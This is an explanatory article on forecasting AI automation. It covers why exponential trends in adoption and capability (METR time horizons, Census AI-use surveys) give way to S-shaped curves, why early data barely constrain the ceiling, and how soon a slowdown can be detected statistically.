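# When exponential forecasts of AI automation break, and how early saturation can be detected

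## What does it mean for an exponential forecast of AI automation to break?

Many forecasts of how much human work artificial intelligence (AI) will take over start with a quantity that has grown by a steady percentage each year and assume it will keep growing at that rate. Such a forecast breaks when the quantity departs from this trend and does not return to it. Usually growth slows, because many of these quantities have a limit, but it can also speed up. How soon a break can be detected depends on the curve the quantity follows and on exactly what it measures.

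### Exponential and logistic growth

A quantity y grows exponentially when its growth per unit of time, written y', is proportional to its present level:

y' = ky

The solution to y' = ky is y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting level. The relative growth rate, y'/y = k, is constant, and so is the doubling time, about 0.69/k.

In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst published a variant for populations that run short of food or space:

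y' = ky(1 − y/L)

This is the logistic equation, and L is the ceiling at which growth stops. Ecologists call L the carrying capacity, which *Deeper into Logistic Growth*, a teaching text on population dynamics, defines as the largest number of individuals that an environment can support. The solution is an S-shaped curve, y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). Its relative growth rate is k(1 − y/L), which falls linearly as y rises. The rate is 99% of k when y is at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10%, and 50% at 50%. Absolute growth is fastest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, which the curve reaches at time t₀.

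Far below the ceiling, the exponential and logistic equations are almost the same. In Math Insight's *Developing a logistic model to describe bacteria growth*, for example, an exponential curve fitted the first 64 minutes of growth in a culture of the bacterium *V. natriegens* well, but the measurement at 80 minutes fell below the curve, probably because the bacteria had begun to use up the resources around them.

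The shape of a growth curve on a chart depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale, an exponential curve keeps getting steeper, while a logistic curve does so only until its inflection point and then flattens. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, exponential growth is a straight line. A logistic curve starts as nearly the same line and then bends towards the horizontal. The log-odds scale plots ln(y/(L − y)), the logarithm of the part already reached divided by the part still to come, where L is the ceiling. On this scale a logistic curve is a straight line with slope k, and an exponential curve bends upwards and goes to infinity as y approaches L. Drawing a log-odds chart requires choosing a value for L first, and if the true ceiling is lower than that value, even a perfect logistic curve flattens.

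A share, such as the percentage of firms that use AI, cannot exceed 100%. A share that starts at 1% and doubles every year reaches 64% after six years and cannot double again. The table compares that path with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 100% and almost the same initial growth.

| Year | Exponential share | Logistic share | Growth of the logistic share over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
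| 0 | 1% | 1.0% | |
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 98% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 7.5% | 93% |
| 4 | 16% | 13.9% | 86% |
| 5 | 32% | 24.4% | 76% |
| 6 | 64% | 39.3% | 61% |
| 7 | impossible | 56.4% | 44% |

After three years the curves are half a percentage point apart, which is one standard error in a simple random sample of 3,000 firms. After six years they are 25 points apart. Growth in a share must eventually slow because a share cannot exceed 100%, so the uncertainty is about when it will slow.

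The same arithmetic applies to real data. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 and stood at about 18% at the end of that year. Another three and a half years of 68% annual growth would take the share past 100%.

### Three kinds of series

People use the phrase "AI automation" for at least three different quantities, and only some of them are shares.

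Capability is what an AI system can do when tested. The best-known data series on capability is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a system is expected to complete with a given probability, usually 50%. The time horizon has no natural ceiling because it is measured in hours. A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, but that limit comes from the test rather than the system's capability.

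The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects such as animations, architectural drawings and web applications. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the test's headline figure, the "automation rate", as the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score on the 240 projects rose from 2.5% at the test's launch to 16.1%. The name "automation rate" can mislead, because the increase is in capability and doesn't show whether any client has given such a project to AI. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this test and two similar ones in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that even high scores would not imply the end-to-end automation of digital professions,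 because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

Adoption is the share of firms or people who use AI at all. It cannot exceed 100%, but the figure depends heavily on whether each firm or each person counts as one unit. Allen compares three US surveys from late 2025: about 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for work, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. A company with 10,000 employees counts once in the first figure and 10,000 times in the last. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applied employment weights to the survey behind the 18% figure and got 32%. Most of the gap between 18% and 78% must therefore come from other differences, such as the sample, the wording of the questions and the people who answer them.

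Adoption rates don't measure intensity of use, meaning how much adopters use AI. Intensity is often low. In Allen's figures, 41% of workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half do in only 40% of occupations. Intensity has a ceiling of 100% when measured as a share of working hours, but no fixed ceiling when measured by the number of tasks or the amount of text processed.

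The automation share is the share of work that AI does in place of people. Most forecasts of automation are really about this share, which has a ceiling of at most 100%. Nobody measures it directly. The nearest regular figure is an estimate of time saved, from a quarterly survey of US workers. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports this estimate alongside the survey's figures for adoption and intensity of use. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Over roughly the same period, the share of work hours with AI assistance rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

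If AI users work about as many hours as everyone else, the average user had AI assistance in about 15% of working hours at the start and 16% at the end. Most of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users, and it would slow sharply if adoption stopped and the assisted share of each user's hours kept growing at its present pace. Hours saved are a rough proxy for the automation share because they are self-reported and exclude work that AI does with no employee involved. They are also noisy from quarter to quarter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) reports a fall from 1.81% to 1.75% in the middle of 2025 and then a rise to 2.16% by early 2026.

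### Four ways a trend breaks

A real ceiling ends growth because little remains to convert. The ceiling for adoption is at most 100%, and may be well below that if some firms never find a use for AI. New technology can also raise a ceiling, so a series that has leveled off may start growing again. *Carrying Capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) extends the logistic equation so that the ceiling, L, itself rises along a logistic curve, and fits the result to several countries' human populations, which had outgrown earlier limits.

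A measurement ceiling looks like a real slowdown on a chart. The series flattens or becomes too noisy to read because the test or survey has run out of range, while the thing it measures keeps growing. METR warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls that set "nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. That left so few hard tasks that the estimate of its time horizon, about 12 hours, had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Fixing a measurement ceiling requires a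 harder test, which statistical work on the old series cannot replace.

Faulty measurement can also make growth look faster than it is. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" and started asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". Allen notes that reported adoption in manufacturing jumped by 159%, or 7.5 percentage points, between the old series and the new one.

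Growth can also slow because one of its inputs can no longer grow as fast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Developers had been devoting a fast-rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, and that share cannot keep multiplying once it is a sizable fraction of the total. The limited quantity is again a share, but here it is the share of an input and not the trend being forecast. When that share stops rising, capability can keep growing at whatever pace the remaining inputs allow, so the trend becomes less steep but does not level off as it would at a real ceiling.

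The last kind of break is a change of regime, in which the process behind the growth changes and the growth rate changes too, possibly to a higher one. The same LessWrong post reports that METR's time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about 3.3-fold a year on the older estimate. A forecaster who extended the older trend would have underestimated the growth.

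AI that does AI research may accelerate progress further. METR looked for this effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the difference. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the finding holds, it is evidence against the slowdown predicted in the LessWrong post, at least up to October. However, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed rules out only the strongest claims about computing power as a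 bottleneck, and that a shortage of it could still slow progress later.

Mathematically, there is reason to expect departures from exponential growth in both directions. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) considers growth of the form A' = kAʳ, where A is the level of technology. Growth is exponential only if r equals exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge case. If r is below 1, the relative growth rate falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the relative growth rate rises and A becomes infinite at a finite date, which in practice means that the equation no longer describes anything. The value of r depends on how research works. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) starts from a standard economic model, A' = A^(1−β)E^λ, where β is how much harder new ideas become to find, E is research effort and λ is the return on that effort. If AI systems make E grow in proportion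 to A, r becomes 1 − β + λ, and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. Adoption and the automation share can also grow faster than exponentially, but only for a time, because both have ceilings.

### What a forecaster may want to detect

"Slowing down" can mean that relative growth is falling, that the inflection point has passed, or that the curve is visibly approaching its ceiling. On a logistic curve, these happen years apart. In the table above, relative growth falls from the first year onwards, but the inflection point comes after 6.6 years, when the share reaches 50%. Meanwhile, the yearly gains grow from 1 percentage point in the first year to 17 in the seventh, so the series seems to be speeding up on a linear scale while its relative growth drops by more than half.

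Relative growth can fall even when there is no ceiling. With r = ½ in the equation above, A grows roughly with the square of time, so its percentage gain shrinks every year but it keeps growing without limit. An inflection point is stronger evidence of a ceiling, but forecasters can calculate the ceiling's height from it only if they already know the shape of the curve. On a logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the level at the inflection point, but the ratio differs for other S-shaped curves.

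Claims about inflection points can also depend as much on the model as on the data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to METR's series and dates one inflection point, for the underlying language models, to just after September 2024. The paper explicitly assumes that progress will plateau unless there is a significant breakthrough. Under that assumption, the data can help date an inflection point but can hardly show that there is none. The height of the ceiling is the hardest of the three to estimate. Small differences in early data lead to very different ceilings, which METR gives as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to its time horizons.

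Whether a technology has "taken off" or "matured" depends on the convention used to date those stages. Levinson, in *The 'b's' Knees*, compared several rules for dating the start and end of the rapid phase of a logistic curve. Two use chosen percentages of the ceiling. A third uses the times when the tangent at the steepest point meets zero and the ceiling, and a fourth uses the times of greatest acceleration and deceleration. Levinson showed that each rule amounts to a fixed pair of percentages, and applied the rules to an artificial, noise-free curve. The dates below for the 10–90% rule follow from the same curve.

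| Rule | Start and end, as a share of the ceiling | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–90% | 10% and 90% | 2005.7 | 2018.3 |
| Tangent | 11.92% and 88.08% | 2006.3 | 2017.7 |
| 15–85% | 15% and 85% | 2007.0 | 2017.0 |
| Greatest acceleration and deceleration | 21.13% and 78.87% | 2008.2 | 2015.8 |

Two analysts could thus disagree by two and a half years about when the same curve took off, even with complete data. Applying any of the rules also requires knowing the ceiling, which here is the share of firms that will eventually use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Adoption has therefore taken off by all four rules if only half of firms will ever use AI, but by only the first three if all of them eventually will.

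## Why do early data say so little about the ceiling?

The ceiling of a growth curve is hard to estimate from early data because it has almost no effect on them. On a logistic curve that has reached 2% of its ceiling, the relative growth rate is still 98% of its starting value. The only evidence of the ceiling is that 2% drop, which noise can easily hide. Whatever slows growth later may also not have begun to act yet, in which case even perfect measurements would not reveal it.

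### The damping term

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write all S-shaped curves in one form:

y' = k H(y) y

Here k is the relative growth rate far below the ceiling, and H is the damping term, the fraction of that rate that remains when the quantity is at level y. H starts at 1, never rises, and reaches 0 at the ceiling L. For a logistic curve, H(y) = 1 − y/L, which is a straight line. Other S-shaped curves have a differently shaped H. If H stays at 1, growth is exponential.

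Rearranging the equation gives H(y) = y'/(ky), so the damping at any level is the relative growth rate at that level divided by its starting value, k. A series that has climbed from 0 to 10% therefore contains information about H only between 0 and 10%. The ceiling is the level at which H reaches zero, and the inflection point is the level at which yH(y) is largest. Early in the curve, both levels are above the range the data cover.

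Estimating the ceiling from early data takes two steps. The first is to infer the early part of H from noisy measurements, which more or better data make easier. The second is to infer the rest of H from that early part, which requires an assumption about H's shape that early data can't test.

### Identifiability in principle and in practice

Statisticians call these difficulties structural and practical non-identifiability. A model is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine its parameters, and practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine them precisely enough to be useful. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of structural failure. In the formula a·exp(bx + c), raising a and lowering c can leave the curve unchanged, so no amount of data can determine their separate values. The paper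 calls structural identifiability a minimum requirement, because a model that lacks it cannot be practically identifiable either.

The logistic curve passes the structural test because three exact values determine its three parameters (k, L and the date of the inflection point). The Bass model, a standard model of product adoption in which some people adopt on their own and others imitate earlier adopters, also passes. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) showed that a noise-free record of adoption over any interval, however short, fixes all the model's parameters, including the eventual number of adopters. Neither result holds when the data are noisy.

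Fisher information is the usual measure of how much data can reveal about a parameter. It compares the parameter's effect on the expected data with the size of the noise. If a small change in the parameter would move the expected data by far more than the noise does, information is high and the estimate can be precise. If the data would barely move, many values of the parameter fit about equally well, and a graph of fit against parameter value shows a plateau instead of a sharp peak. The inverse of Fisher information sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate (one that is right on average).

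The logistic share tabulated in the previous section reached 7.5% in year 3. Raising the growth rate k by 1% would have raised that figure by 1.9%, while raising the ceiling by 1% would have raised it by 0.07%. Information grows with the square of this sensitivity, so the year-3 observation carries more than 800 times as much information about the growth rate as about the ceiling, for equal percentage changes in each. By year 7, when the share has passed 56%, the ratio falls to about 14.

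Baek and colleagues worked out how information about the ceiling builds up in the Bass model as people adopt. Each new adoption comes after a random wait, and the ceiling affects the average wait only through the share of potential adopters who are left. When k people out of an eventual N have adopted, the next wait contributes information of k²/(N²(N − k)²). The first m adoptions together contribute roughly m³/(3N⁴) when m is far below N. Doubling the number of adoptions therefore multiplies the information by eight, so the most recent half of them supply seven-eighths of it. If the market is twice as large, the same number of adoptions provides only a sixteenth of the information.

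The growth rate is much easier to learn than the ceiling. In the epidemic model that Baek and colleagues also studied, the number of cases needed to estimate the rate of spread to a given accuracy does not depend on population size. Their limit applies only to unbiased estimates. It also assumes that the model is correct and that its other parameters are known, so real forecasters usually face a harder problem.

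Late data have the opposite weakness. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) simulated coral regrowing on a reef along a logistic curve with a ceiling at about 80% of the area. They sampled it at 2.7, 6.8 and 11 years. With only the two later dates, they could not pin down the growth rate and the starting level. When they estimated the growth rate and the ceiling from only the two earlier dates, the confidence region was "extremely wide", because a slower growth rate can offset a higher ceiling when there are only two dates. This is not purely a result about early data, since their parameters put the coral at about 10% of its ceiling at the first date but more than 80% at the second. Sharp and colleagues suggest that the first date may have provided no information about the ceiling.

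The ceiling of a growth curve makes no visible difference to the first few years, so a curve with the wrong ceiling can still fit the data already collected. But the long-run forecast depends almost entirely on the ceiling. Preston and colleagues warn more generally that a parameter can be unimportant for the data used to fit a model and still become critical when the model is used to predict something else.

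### Three values and a 3% error

The effect of noise is easiest to see with the smallest possible dataset. On a logistic curve, 1/y equals 1/L plus a term that shrinks by the same factor in every time step. Three equally spaced values y₁, y₂ and y₃ are therefore enough to solve for the ceiling:

1/L = (1/(y₁y₃) − 1/y₂²) / (1/y₁ + 1/y₃ − 2/y₂)

If the values are 1.961, 3.846 and 7.407, the formula gives a ceiling of 100. The quantity grew by 96% in the first step and 93% in the second, and the estimate depends entirely on the difference between those percentages. The table shows how the estimate changes if the first and last values are exact but the middle one contains a small error.

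| Error in the middle value | Middle value | Estimated k per step | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3% | 3.962 | 0.79 | 27 |
| +1% | 3.885 | 0.72 | 50 |
| none | 3.846 | 0.69 | 100 |
| −0.5% | 3.827 | 0.68 | 215 |
| −1% | 3.808 | 0.66 | none |
| −3% | 3.731 | 0.60 | none |

An upward error of 1% halves the estimated ceiling, and a downward error of 0.9% removes it, because the three values then lie on an exact exponential. With a larger downward error, growth seems to speed up, 1/L becomes negative, and the fitted curve goes to infinity. The estimate of k changes by no more than about 14% throughout.

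Surveys usually have larger errors than these. If the values were percentages of firms, a simple random sample would need about 28,000 firms to get the standard error of the middle value down to 3% of that value, and about 300,000 to get it down to 0.9%. A 3% error matters less near the inflection point of the same curve. With values of 33.3, 50 and 66.7, such an error in the middle one gives a ceiling of 85 or 151 instead of 100. The estimate is still imprecise, but the error is no longer large enough to leave doubt about whether there is a ceiling.

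Having more than three observations helps because independent errors partly cancel. The next section covers how many are needed and how far along the curve they must extend.

### When perfect data are not enough

Everything so far has assumed that the curve is logistic, so that damping begins at once and grows in a straight line. If it doesn't, removing the noise may not help. Sandberg and colleagues make the point with a family of curves whose damping term is

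H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

For any level below half the ceiling, the second expression is greater than 1, so H equals 1 and growth is exactly exponential. Above half the ceiling, H falls linearly to zero. Even perfect data from below L/2 therefore cannot identify the ceiling, because two curves with the same k and starting level but different ceilings are identical until they reach half the lower ceiling. If AI adoption followed such a curve, a ceiling of 20% of firms and a ceiling of 100% would produce exactly the same figures until adoption reached 10%.

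These curves also lack the long decline in relative growth that precedes a logistic curve's inflection point. Their inflection point falls exactly where damping begins, so the relative growth rate stays steady until absolute growth starts to shrink.

The formula is artificial, but damping also switches on late in some real systems, such as small clusters of tumour cells grown in a laboratory. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* compares several models of these clusters, including three based on nutrient supply. In the simplest of those three, oxygen and other nutrients can reach only a certain distance into the cluster. Until the cluster's radius exceeds that distance, every cell has enough and the cluster grows exponentially. After that, cells at the centre die and overall growth slows. A logistic curve fitted to noise-free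 data from one of the two more detailed nutrient models explained 99.8% of the variance and came close to the true maximum size. However, it overestimated the initial growth rate by 21%, because a logistic curve has no purely exponential phase. The fit could estimate the maximum because the data covered the slowdown. Data from the exponential phase alone would have given no basis for estimating it.

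Damping can also arrive late because the population is mixed. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion in two groups, containing 10% and 90% of the people. In one version, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group were immune, and everyone who caught the disease became infectious after a day. A second version used quite different immunity rates and incubation times. The two curves of total cases coincided for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so no fitting method could have told them apart before then.

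Adoption of a technology may work in the same way. Marketers often divide buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. The inflection point comes between the two majorities, and the ceiling depends on all five groups, but early data come only from the first two. If the later groups have different needs or hear about new products differently, growth among the first two doesn't show where adoption will stop. A steady rise in AI use among software companies, for example, is weak evidence about construction firms.

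Even data that run to the inflection point may not be enough to determine the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues drew four curves that were identical up to an inflection point at a level of 0.5 and then differed only in how steeply H fell. With the slopes they chose, the ceilings range from about 0.67 to 1.

Assuming a logistic curve, which has only three parameters to estimate, understates the uncertainty about the ceiling. The calculation will produce a ceiling, often with a reasonably small margin of error, but that margin covers only the noise and leaves out the chance that H has another shape. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty".

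### Estimates that come from the assumptions

The three published results below look more encouraging, but part or all of the apparent precision in each comes from something other than early data.

The first is a simulation by Sandberg and colleagues. They took five samples from a logistic curve with growth rate k = 1, ceiling L = 1 and an inflection point at time 0. The samples all came before the inflection point, at times −5 to −1. To each value they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, which is larger than any of the first three true values. They then estimated the ceiling by Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a range of values considered possible, with a weight on each) and adjusts it using the data. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when k was unknown and 1.04 when it was known.

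Both averages are close to the truth, largely because of the prior. It gave equal weight to every ceiling between 0 and 2, so no estimate could exceed 2, and a forecaster who ignored the data and used the prior's average would have estimated exactly 1, the true ceiling. Knowing the growth rate k also helped less than the averages suggest. It removed most of the bias, but the standard deviations were 0.19 with k known and 0.14 with k unknown. If these describe the spread of estimates between repetitions, the typical error of a single estimate was about 0.19 with k known and 0.18 with k unknown.

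A prior can shape an answer in the same way with real data. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Population Dynamics and Conservation Implications of the Naturally Rewilded Milu Deer*, analysed a herd in China that grew from 27 animals in 2006 to 400 in 2025. Exponential and logistic curves fitted the counts almost equally well. Their Bayesian estimate of the ceiling was 905 animals, with a 95% interval from 730 to 997. But the prior had ruled out anything above 1,000, and the interval ends just below that limit.

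A second method, least squares, gave a ceiling of 984, but this offers little independent support because the result depended on a cap that Zhou and colleagues had placed on another parameter, a. Together, a and the ceiling set the herd's starting size, so for a herd that begins with about 26 animals, the cap on a limits the ceiling to about 984. The estimate of a was exactly at its cap. The two methods' estimates of the growth rate differed by only 1.3%. Zhou and colleagues describe the ceiling as weakly identifiable and recommend treating the figure as preliminary.

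The most optimistic finding comes from a study of epidemics, *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, in which Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025) examined six growth models, several of them generalisations of the logistic curve. All six were structurally identifiable, although one, which follows people through the stages of infection, required the population size to be known beforehand. They then fitted five of the models to outbreaks of mpox, COVID-19 and Ebola, generated 1,000 artificial datasets for each at noise levels labelled 1% to 20%, and refitted the models. They judged all five practically identifiable.

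This doesn't contradict the pessimistic results, because the outbreak data included the peak and the decline, where the damping term's effect is already visible. The noise also seems to have been much smaller than labeled. For one model of the mpox outbreak, with a final size of 29,000 cases, the estimates at "20%" noise ranged only from 28,998 to 29,002. Errors of 20% in every weekly count would have scattered the estimates by hundreds or thousands of cases. An error of 0.2 cases per week would produce about the reported range. Liyanage and colleagues therefore mainly establish that these models have no structural flaw.

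Preston and colleagues recommend that forecasters generate artificial data from a curve with a known ceiling, matching the real series in length and noise, and then try to recover the ceiling from that data. Repeating this with several ceilings and several shapes of H shows how much an estimate depends on the data and how much on the assumptions.

### What would make the ceiling identifiable

The information missing from the early data has to come from somewhere else, and the most useful addition is the ceiling itself. In the three-value example, a forecaster who knows that the curve is logistic and that its ceiling is 100 can calculate the rest of the curve from the first and last values. A 3% error in the last value then moves the predicted date of the halfway point by only about an eighth of a time step.

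Baek and colleagues found a similar effect in US records of visits to doctors for flu-like illness. When an outbreak was two-thirds of the way to its peak, they tried to predict the peak number of infections. About half of the predictions were wrong by more than 50% when they estimated the effective population size from the data so far. That share fell to slightly more than a tenth when they took the size from the complete season.

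Real forecasters can't look up the end of the season, so they need another source for the ceiling, which theory sometimes provides. In the simplest models of an epidemic, infections stop growing once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has had the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the outset. If R₀ is 2, that share is a half. But the formula assumes that everyone mixes at random, and R₀ is uncertain for a new disease. AI adoption has no comparable formula, only an upper bound of 100%.

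Another source of information about the ceiling is a similar population that is further along. For COVID-19, Baek and colleagues estimated the effective population size in US regions where new infections had already peaked, then used regional characteristics to extend the estimates to regions where infections had not yet peaked. Early in the outbreak, this gave much better forecasts than fitting each region separately. The method works only if the two sets of regions are similar after accounting for those characteristics, and this condition fails in the contagion with two groups.

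Knowing the mechanism can help even before damping begins. In the tumour example, a biologist who has measured how far nutrients penetrate can predict during exponential growth the size at which growth will start to slow. If the biologist also knows how fast cells divide and how fast dead material disappears, they can predict the final size. Of these three quantities, the growth curve gives only the rate of cell division.

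Symmetry helps less. If yH(y) is symmetric, as it is on a logistic curve, the second half of the curve is the first half rotated 180 degrees. A forecaster with good reason to expect symmetry can double the level at the inflection point to get the ceiling, but only after seeing that point. A good fit to the first half doesn't justify expecting symmetry, because curves with the same first half can have very different second halves.

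Preston and colleagues also suggest measuring something different, which may be the most practical approach for adoption. The unseen part of the damping term depends on the firms and people who have not yet adopted AI. Asking them whether they have any task they would use AI for, and what stops them, gives direct evidence about that part. A longer record of past adoption may not contain that evidence.

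## How early can a slowdown be detected?

Detecting that growth has begun to slow takes less data than estimating where it will stop. On a logistic curve with quarterly readings and 3% errors, a statistical test will usually detect the slowdown when the quantity has reached about a fifth of its ceiling, roughly two doubling times before the inflection point. Estimating the ceiling to within 20% usually takes data up to about the inflection point. Both figures depend heavily on the size of the errors, and the first also depends on how many false alarms the forecaster will accept.

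### The gap below the original exponential

Let f = y/L be the fraction of the ceiling that a quantity has reached. Long before the inflection point at t₀, a logistic curve almost coincides with the exponential Le^(k(t − t₀)), its original exponential. Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

y / Le^(k(t − t₀)) = 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − f

The logistic curve is therefore 5% below its original exponential when it reaches 5% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the midpoint. The exponential reaches the ceiling when the logistic curve is halfway there.

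A gap of 10% can be hard to detect because forecasters don't know the original exponential and have to estimate it from the same data, which already include the slowdown. The logistic share tabulated earlier starts at 1% of its ceiling and initially doubles every year. After four years it has reached 13.9% of the ceiling and is 13.9% below its original exponential. But an exponential fitted to all 17 quarterly readings has a doubling time of 12.6 months instead of 12, and this slightly slower growth removes more than three-quarters of the gap. The latest reading is only 3% below the fitted curve, and the readings in the middle are up to 1.5% above it.

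What a refitted exponential cannot absorb is the bend. The slope of ln y is the relative growth rate, k(1 − f), and f itself grows at the rate kf(1 − f), so the slope changes at the rate

(ln y)'' = −k²f(1 − f)

This curvature is zero for an exponential. For a logistic curve, it is tiny at first and greatest at the midpoint. A test for a slowdown has to distinguish this curvature from noise in the data.

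The same formulas give the time left until the midpoint, which is log₂((1 − f)/f) initial doubling times of 0.69/k each. The table shows the warning time at several stages and how fast the relative growth rate is falling.

| Fraction of the ceiling reached | Relative growth rate, as a share of k | Fall in that share per initial doubling time | Initial doubling times until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
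| 1% | 99% | 0.7 points | 6.6 |
| 5% | 95% | 3.3 points | 4.2 |
| 10% | 90% | 6.2 points | 3.2 |
| 20% | 80% | 11.1 points | 2.0 |
| 33.3% | 67% | 15.4 points | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 17.3 points | 0 |

Forecasters get less warning of a slowdown when the quantity grows faster. For a series that initially doubles every year, the midpoint comes a little over four years after the series passes 5% of its ceiling. For one that initially doubles every four months, it comes after 17 months. The useful warning is at most this long, because a forecaster needs time to notice the slowdown.

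### A worked example

How much of the warning remains depends on the noise. Suppose each quarterly reading in the yearly-doubling series above has an independent random error of 3%, and the forecaster knows the size of that error. The forecaster fits a quadratic in t to ln y and reports a slowdown if the t² coefficient is so far below zero that noise alone would produce a value that low less than 5% of the time.

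If a forecaster starts watching at 1% of the ceiling, this test has only a 16% chance of detecting the slowdown after three years, at 7.5% of the ceiling. The chance rises to 58% after four years, at 14% of the ceiling, and to 90% after four and a half years, at 19%. By then the midpoint is 2.1 years away, and two-thirds of the 6.6 years of warning possible with perfect knowledge have passed.

More frequent readings help if their errors are independent. Three monthly readings with errors of about 5% average out to about the same precision as one quarterly reading with an error of 3%. Averaging doesn't remove errors that persist from month to month, such as those from a panel of firms that overrepresents one industry. The example's assumption of a constant percentage error is also optimistic. In a random sample of fixed size, a low share has a larger percentage error than a high one, so the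 early readings that determine the straight line would be the least precise.

A statistically significant bend shows only that the relative growth rate has fallen, which can happen without a ceiling. If damping starts only at half the ceiling, as in the curves Sandberg and colleagues constructed, no test could give any warning.

### False alarms and delay

The 5% in the worked example is the false-alarm rate of a single test. Repeating the test as new data arrive raises the chance of mistaking noise for a slowdown at least once. Seventeen independent tests at 5% would produce at least one false alarm 58% of the time. Repeated tests on one growing series share most of their data, so their combined false-alarm rate is lower. If the series in the example were a pure exponential and the forecaster tested it every quarter from the second year to the sixth, the chance of at least one false alarm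 would be roughly one in four.

Waiting for a second alarm in the next quarter gives only limited protection against false alarms. At the four-year mark, the test result has a correlation of about 0.87 with the result one quarter later, because 17 of the 18 readings are the same. Chance variation that triggers one alarm will therefore often trigger the next. Watching many series also makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent series are all growing exponentially, testing each once at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

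The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. Lowering each test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% cuts the chance of any false alarm over the same four years from about one in four to about 1%, but it also delays detection. The table shows when a single test would have a 90% chance of finding the slowdown, interpolated between quarters. The warning is the same number in years and in initial doubling times because the initial doubling time is one year.

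| Error per reading | Level at detection, 5% threshold | Warning before the midpoint | Level at detection, 0.1% threshold | Warning before the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% of the ceiling | 3.3 years | 12% of the ceiling | 2.9 years |
| 3% | 19% | 2.1 years | 24% | 1.6 years |
| 10% | 40% | 0.6 years | 51% | none |

The stricter threshold delays detection by about half a doubling time in each row, while increasing measurement error from 1% to 10% delays it by almost three doubling times. Better measurement therefore gives more warning than a looser threshold does. With 10% errors and the stricter threshold, the forecaster detects the slowdown just after growth has peaked.

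### Why speed-ups can look easier to detect

A sudden change in the growth rate should be easier to detect than a gradual one, and simulations of AI progress seem to confirm this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how soon a forecaster could notice that AI capabilities had begun to improve faster. They first combined scores from 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one capability scale covering 179 models. In their formula, a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped function of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

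The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale, which corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every four to five months. The scale has no built-in upper limit, and steady gains on it correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon, so a speed-up would look like a kink in a straight line.

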